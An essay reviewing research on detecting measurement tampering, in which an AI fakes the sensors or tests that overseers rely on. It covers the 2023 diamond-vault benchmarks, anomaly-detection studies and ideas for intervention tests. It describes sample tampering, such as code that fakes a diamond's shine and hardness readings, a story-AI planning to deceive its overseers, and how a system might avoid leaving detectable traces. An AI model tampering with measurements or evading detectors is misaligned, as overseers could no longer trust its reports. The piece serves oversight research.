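In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) study this problem experimentally with four datasets. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a label for whether the measured outcome actually occurred. When every measurement is positive, they call the example a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't, which means the tampering succeeded.

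| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A program leaves a "Diamond" object in a list | The list's shine, hardness and printed description |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really earns its target profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Whether a rewritten text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference |
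| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | Results of test cases |

In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, the program puts a rock as hard as a diamond in the list and changes the functions that report shine and contents so they always give the expected answers. It then removes the diamond.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn it into a detector without using labels that marked which untrusted examples were fake. They had a *trusted* set of easy examples without tampering. The diamond dataset had 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which were fake positives.

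The most successful method relies on examples of failed tampering. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples where every measurement was positive. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the diamond dataset, it scored 0.93, compared with 0.91 for a probe that looked for positives unlike the trusted ones.

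A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, scored 0.89. It was meant to preserve the link between the diamond and the measurements while weakening the link between tampering and the measurements. But a version without one of its main components scored 0.90, so the intended mechanism probably doesn't explain its success.

These methods beat simple baselines on the diamond dataset, but Roger and colleagues write in one place that four methods came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, and in another that none did. The results were weaker on the stories and the text properties, where the inconsistency probe did best but remained well short of the probe trained on true outcomes. On function correctness, no method clearly beat the baselines.

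Even a score of 0.93 on the diamond dataset doesn't show that the probe tracks the diamond. Roger and colleagues removed every test case in which someone had tampered with a measurement but the diamond was still there. They did this because a detector of either diamonds or tampering would help discourage an AI from tampering. But a "diamond" feature and a "no tampering" feature would rank the remaining cases the same way. Only the removed cases could distinguish the two, because a "diamond" feature should respond to them and a "no tampering" feature should not.

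### Results since 2023

Later studies have mostly tested related problems. In one set of tasks, researchers train a language model to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. A detector is trained on easy questions that mention Alice and then has to flag hard questions that mention Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average score of 0.95 on the scale Roger and colleagues used.

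Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were responding only to the names. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names held out of training. In a comparison using one detector and one model, scores fell or failed to improve on every task but one. With Llama 3.1 8B, detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic tasks, but only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment. The model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on both of those low-scoring tasks.

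The detectors also worked about as well when both characters would give the same answer. For example, one detector for Mistral 7B averaged 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on questions where the answers differed. So it was probably detecting which character the model was imitating, or which rule it was using, rather than whether the answer was false.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods meant to obtain accurate answers without reliable human labels. Some use no labels, and others use training on easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The researchers gave a model correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, and added a note to a randomly chosen solution saying that a character agreed with it. Methods that had worked on the original problems did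 worse, because they partly sorted solutions by agreement instead of correctness. On political statements, most methods picked up political leaning even when the researchers prompted the model about factual accuracy.

The researchers also varied how many training examples were correct or safe, because real tampering may be rare, and included questions without a factual answer. No method was reliable under any of the three conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. The result with the character's agreement is especially relevant to the vault, because a human simulator reports what somebody believes.

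Some evidence suggests that models can do better than the people who label their data. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a method that used no human labels was 80% accurate at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for people. But when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because the model had no basis for connecting a poem's quality with the sun. The method can bring out a distinction that is already prominent in the model, but we can't assume that "the diamond is there" will be more prominent than "people think it is there".

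*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on evaluations of different quality so that it learns how judgments change as oversight improves and answers as an ideal evaluator would. This may work if better evaluators get steadily closer to the truth, but the model could also learn to imitate a more careful human who would still be fooled by the same tampering.

### When the designers wrote the tampering

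Benchmark designers know the true outcomes because they created the tampering, or at least control how somebody else determines them. This lets them score detectors, but the tampering may contain signs of how they made it. The names Alice and Bob were one sign. The generated stories may contain others, since in one fake positive the AI openly describes its plan to deceive its overseers. A detector could learn to recognise descriptions of deception without determining whether the AI had earned the money. Roger and colleagues made this shortcut harder to use by including stories where the AI earns real profits through hacking or forgery.

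They also tested diamond detectors on kinds of action left out of training, and the detectors performed similarly. This is good evidence that the detectors hadn't just memorised particular pieces of code. But the same people wrote all the actions, so the ones left out may have shared a style with the training actions or relied on similar tricks.

Some of the datasets also resemble tampering less closely than others. In the function-correctness dataset, a program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. It passes because the tests are too easy, not because anything has interfered with them. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset and the text-properties dataset lack cases where a failed attempt leaves strong evidence of tampering, so we may learn little from the poor results there about methods that depend on such evidence.

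None of the examples came from a system that was trying to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues recommend training an AI with an incentive to tamper and testing whether their methods can stop it. The AI would then find its own ways to tamper, including some the researchers might not have imagined. It might also learn to avoid leaving inconsistent measurements, which would deprive the most successful probe of its training data.

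Intervening on a feature could test more directly whether it represents the diamond. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a fault in a measurement, which changes only the reading, from a change in the thing itself, which can affect everything that depends on it. Suppose a model predicts the camera's picture, the weight on the diamond's pedestal and what a visitor will find on opening the vault. A researcher then changes the feature from "there" to "gone". All three predictions should change if the feature represents the diamond, but only the predicted picture should change if it represents the camera's picture.

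The test needs some care because people act on what cameras show. If a guard watching the screen would run to the vault, changing the predicted picture could also change the prediction about the guard. Changing a feature that represents what a human would conclude could have the same effect. The prediction about the weight on the pedestal is more informative, since neither the picture nor the guard's opinion directly affects that weight.

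To check the model's answer against the world, the researcher also needs an instrument that the AI can't influence, such as a scale that it can't access and that wasn't used in its training. If the scale shows that the diamond is gone while the cameras still show it in place, she has a correctly labelled case of hidden tampering. She can't get such a case from tampering that the scale also fails to detect.
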